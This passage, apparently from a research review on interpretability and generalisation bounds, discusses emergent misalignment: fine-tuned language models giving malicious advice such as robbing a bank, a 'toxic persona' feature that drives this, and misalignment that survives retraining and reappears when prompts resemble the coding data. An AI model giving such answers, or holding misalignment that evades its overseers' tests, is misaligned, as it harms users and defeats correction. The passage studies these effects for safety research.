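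Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions often differed even though their average losses were nearly equal. The result therefore supports the argument from equal losses better than it supports the theorem. The networks' representations also had only two dimensions, which limits how many classes can be next to each other.

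Two models do have similar representations if they are close on a stricter measure of distance, which also accounts for unlikely outputs. If this distance is at most ε, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. For a model with 768 dimensions, like the smallest GPT-2, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00065.

Ordinary training may produce more agreement than these results require. In the experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, wider networks learned more similar representations. Simon and colleagues review evidence that separately trained networks often converge on similar representations as they get larger, although the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. The theorem also covers only the final layer, but most circuits are in earlier layers.

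### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

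The flawed code alone does not explain the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. Researchers have since reproduced it widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after training on insecure code in all four model families tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5.

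In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. One version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning.

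The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the fine-tuning loss because it makes bad advice more likely, but it also makes the model behave badly on other subjects.

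Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. When the extracted directions were added to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

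This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the intended narrow behaviour, so the experiment does not show that this behaviour can be separated from the broader misalignment. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the difference between insecure code and its educational version seen in other models. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version. The directions help explain how misalignment spreads in this model, but not why the educational framing prevented it in others.

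### What a bound on the fine-tuning loss would have said

A generalisation bound for this fine-tuning would limit the model's loss on new coding requests from the same source, where the expected answers are again insecure code. If the bound were tight and the training loss low, it would guarantee that the model had learned to write insecure code. It would not cover the model's answers to someone who is bored or needs money, because the fine-tuning data contain no such questions.

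Nobody could have used the bound to predict that the two framings would have different effects. If fine-tuning on each version of the data gives the same training loss and an equally compressible change to the model, both models get the same guarantee, even though only one becomes broadly misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment on unrelated questions mostly increased as the loss on the narrow fine-tuning data fell. They also fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, and found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. So loss predicted misalignment when the model and data stayed the same, much as it predicted benchmark scores for models that shared one training method. But researchers could learn this relation only by measuring misalignment.

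A direct test could still have given a guarantee. With 1,000 independent questions from a stated source, the true rate of misaligned answers would be at most about 4 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95% confidence. But in 2025 people had little reason to test a coding model with questions such as what its plans were for ruling the world.

Even after a misaligned model has been retrained, it is difficult to choose questions that show whether any misalignment remains. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in a model. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o model retrained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When the prompt resembled its earlier coding data, the model still gave misaligned answers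 to two of the eight questions.

### How much these explanations cover

Most explanations of this kind cover a small part of what a model does. A "toxic persona" feature helps explain one change in behaviour, but not how the model chooses a particular crime to recommend. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how such features produce behaviour, and that understanding this better may require analysing circuits. Li and Webb's small networks reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier researchers had found in large language models. The small networks inferred the pattern in a similar way but applied it differently.

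More than one circuit can also fit the same behaviour. Sun notes that the circuit researchers find may depend heavily on how they measure performance and how much of it they allow to be lost, and that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. Removing connections one at a time, as Sun does, can also miss calculations that are duplicated. If a network calculated the carry in two places and either was enough, removing one would change nothing, so both would appear unimportant.

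Researchers have also found most of these explanations after they already knew about the behaviour, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. Their toxic persona feature did become more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still scored 0% for misalignment, which appeared with more bad data. This increase would be a useful early warning, but they had already picked out the feature by its effect on misalignment.

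To see what they could have found without that knowledge, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona was among the top 100, but someone would still have had to examine these features and recognise the dangerous one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues came closer to forecasting alignment scores on individual questions. A model's activations on each question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. However, the researchers had to fit the prediction to other questions' scores from after fine-tuning, so it could not have revealed the problem in advance.

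### Algorithms and physics

Eberle and colleagues think interpretability researchers too often examine circuits without a clear hypothesis, and that current findings are largely fragmented. They propose building a library of basic operations, such as copying a token or linking a name to a description, and studying how models combine them. Researchers would start with a known algorithm for a task and test whether the model's activity matches it.

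Their own example shows how difficult this is. They gave two Llama-3.1 models a description of connected rooms and asked whether a path led from the lobby to a particular room. Two candidate algorithms were breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away before going further, and depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying the next. They treated each layer of the smaller model as one search step, represented by the two rooms with the most similar activations. On average, these steps matched only 18% of a breadth-first search and 24% of a depth-first search.

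They conclude that the models do not use either algorithm. But the test assumes that each layer carries out one step, so a model that spread its search differently across the layers would also match poorly. *AlgoTrace* (2025) continues this work by comparing which basic operations appear in the responses of Phi-4 and a version of it trained for reasoning. It suggests that different models may combine these operations in different ways, which would limit how far one library of operations could be used across models.

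Simon and colleagues call for a quantitative theory that would resemble physics, which they name learning mechanics. Its equations would describe how quantities such as the loss or the sharpness of the solution change during training. They point to idealised networks that theorists can solve exactly, to simple laws that hold across many models, and to patterns that recur in different architectures. One practical success is a way of scaling a network's settings with its width, so that developers can find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much wider one.

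Simon and colleagues also want to derive the preference for simple functions from the architecture, the data and the steps of training. They compare their approach to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as still largely qualitative, to biology.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* is partly an appeal for support, and *Quick Paper Review*, a commentary on an online forum, calls it more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment. The paper's aims are also limited, since learning mechanics would mainly predict averages over a whole network. Simon and colleagues accept that it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning without help from interpretability. To predict emergent misalignment, learning mechanics would have to explain why fine-tuning strengthens a general malicious character when learning only to write insecure code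 would also lower the loss. Soligo and colleagues have some evidence, summarised by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, that the general solution is more stable than the narrow one and easier for training to reach.
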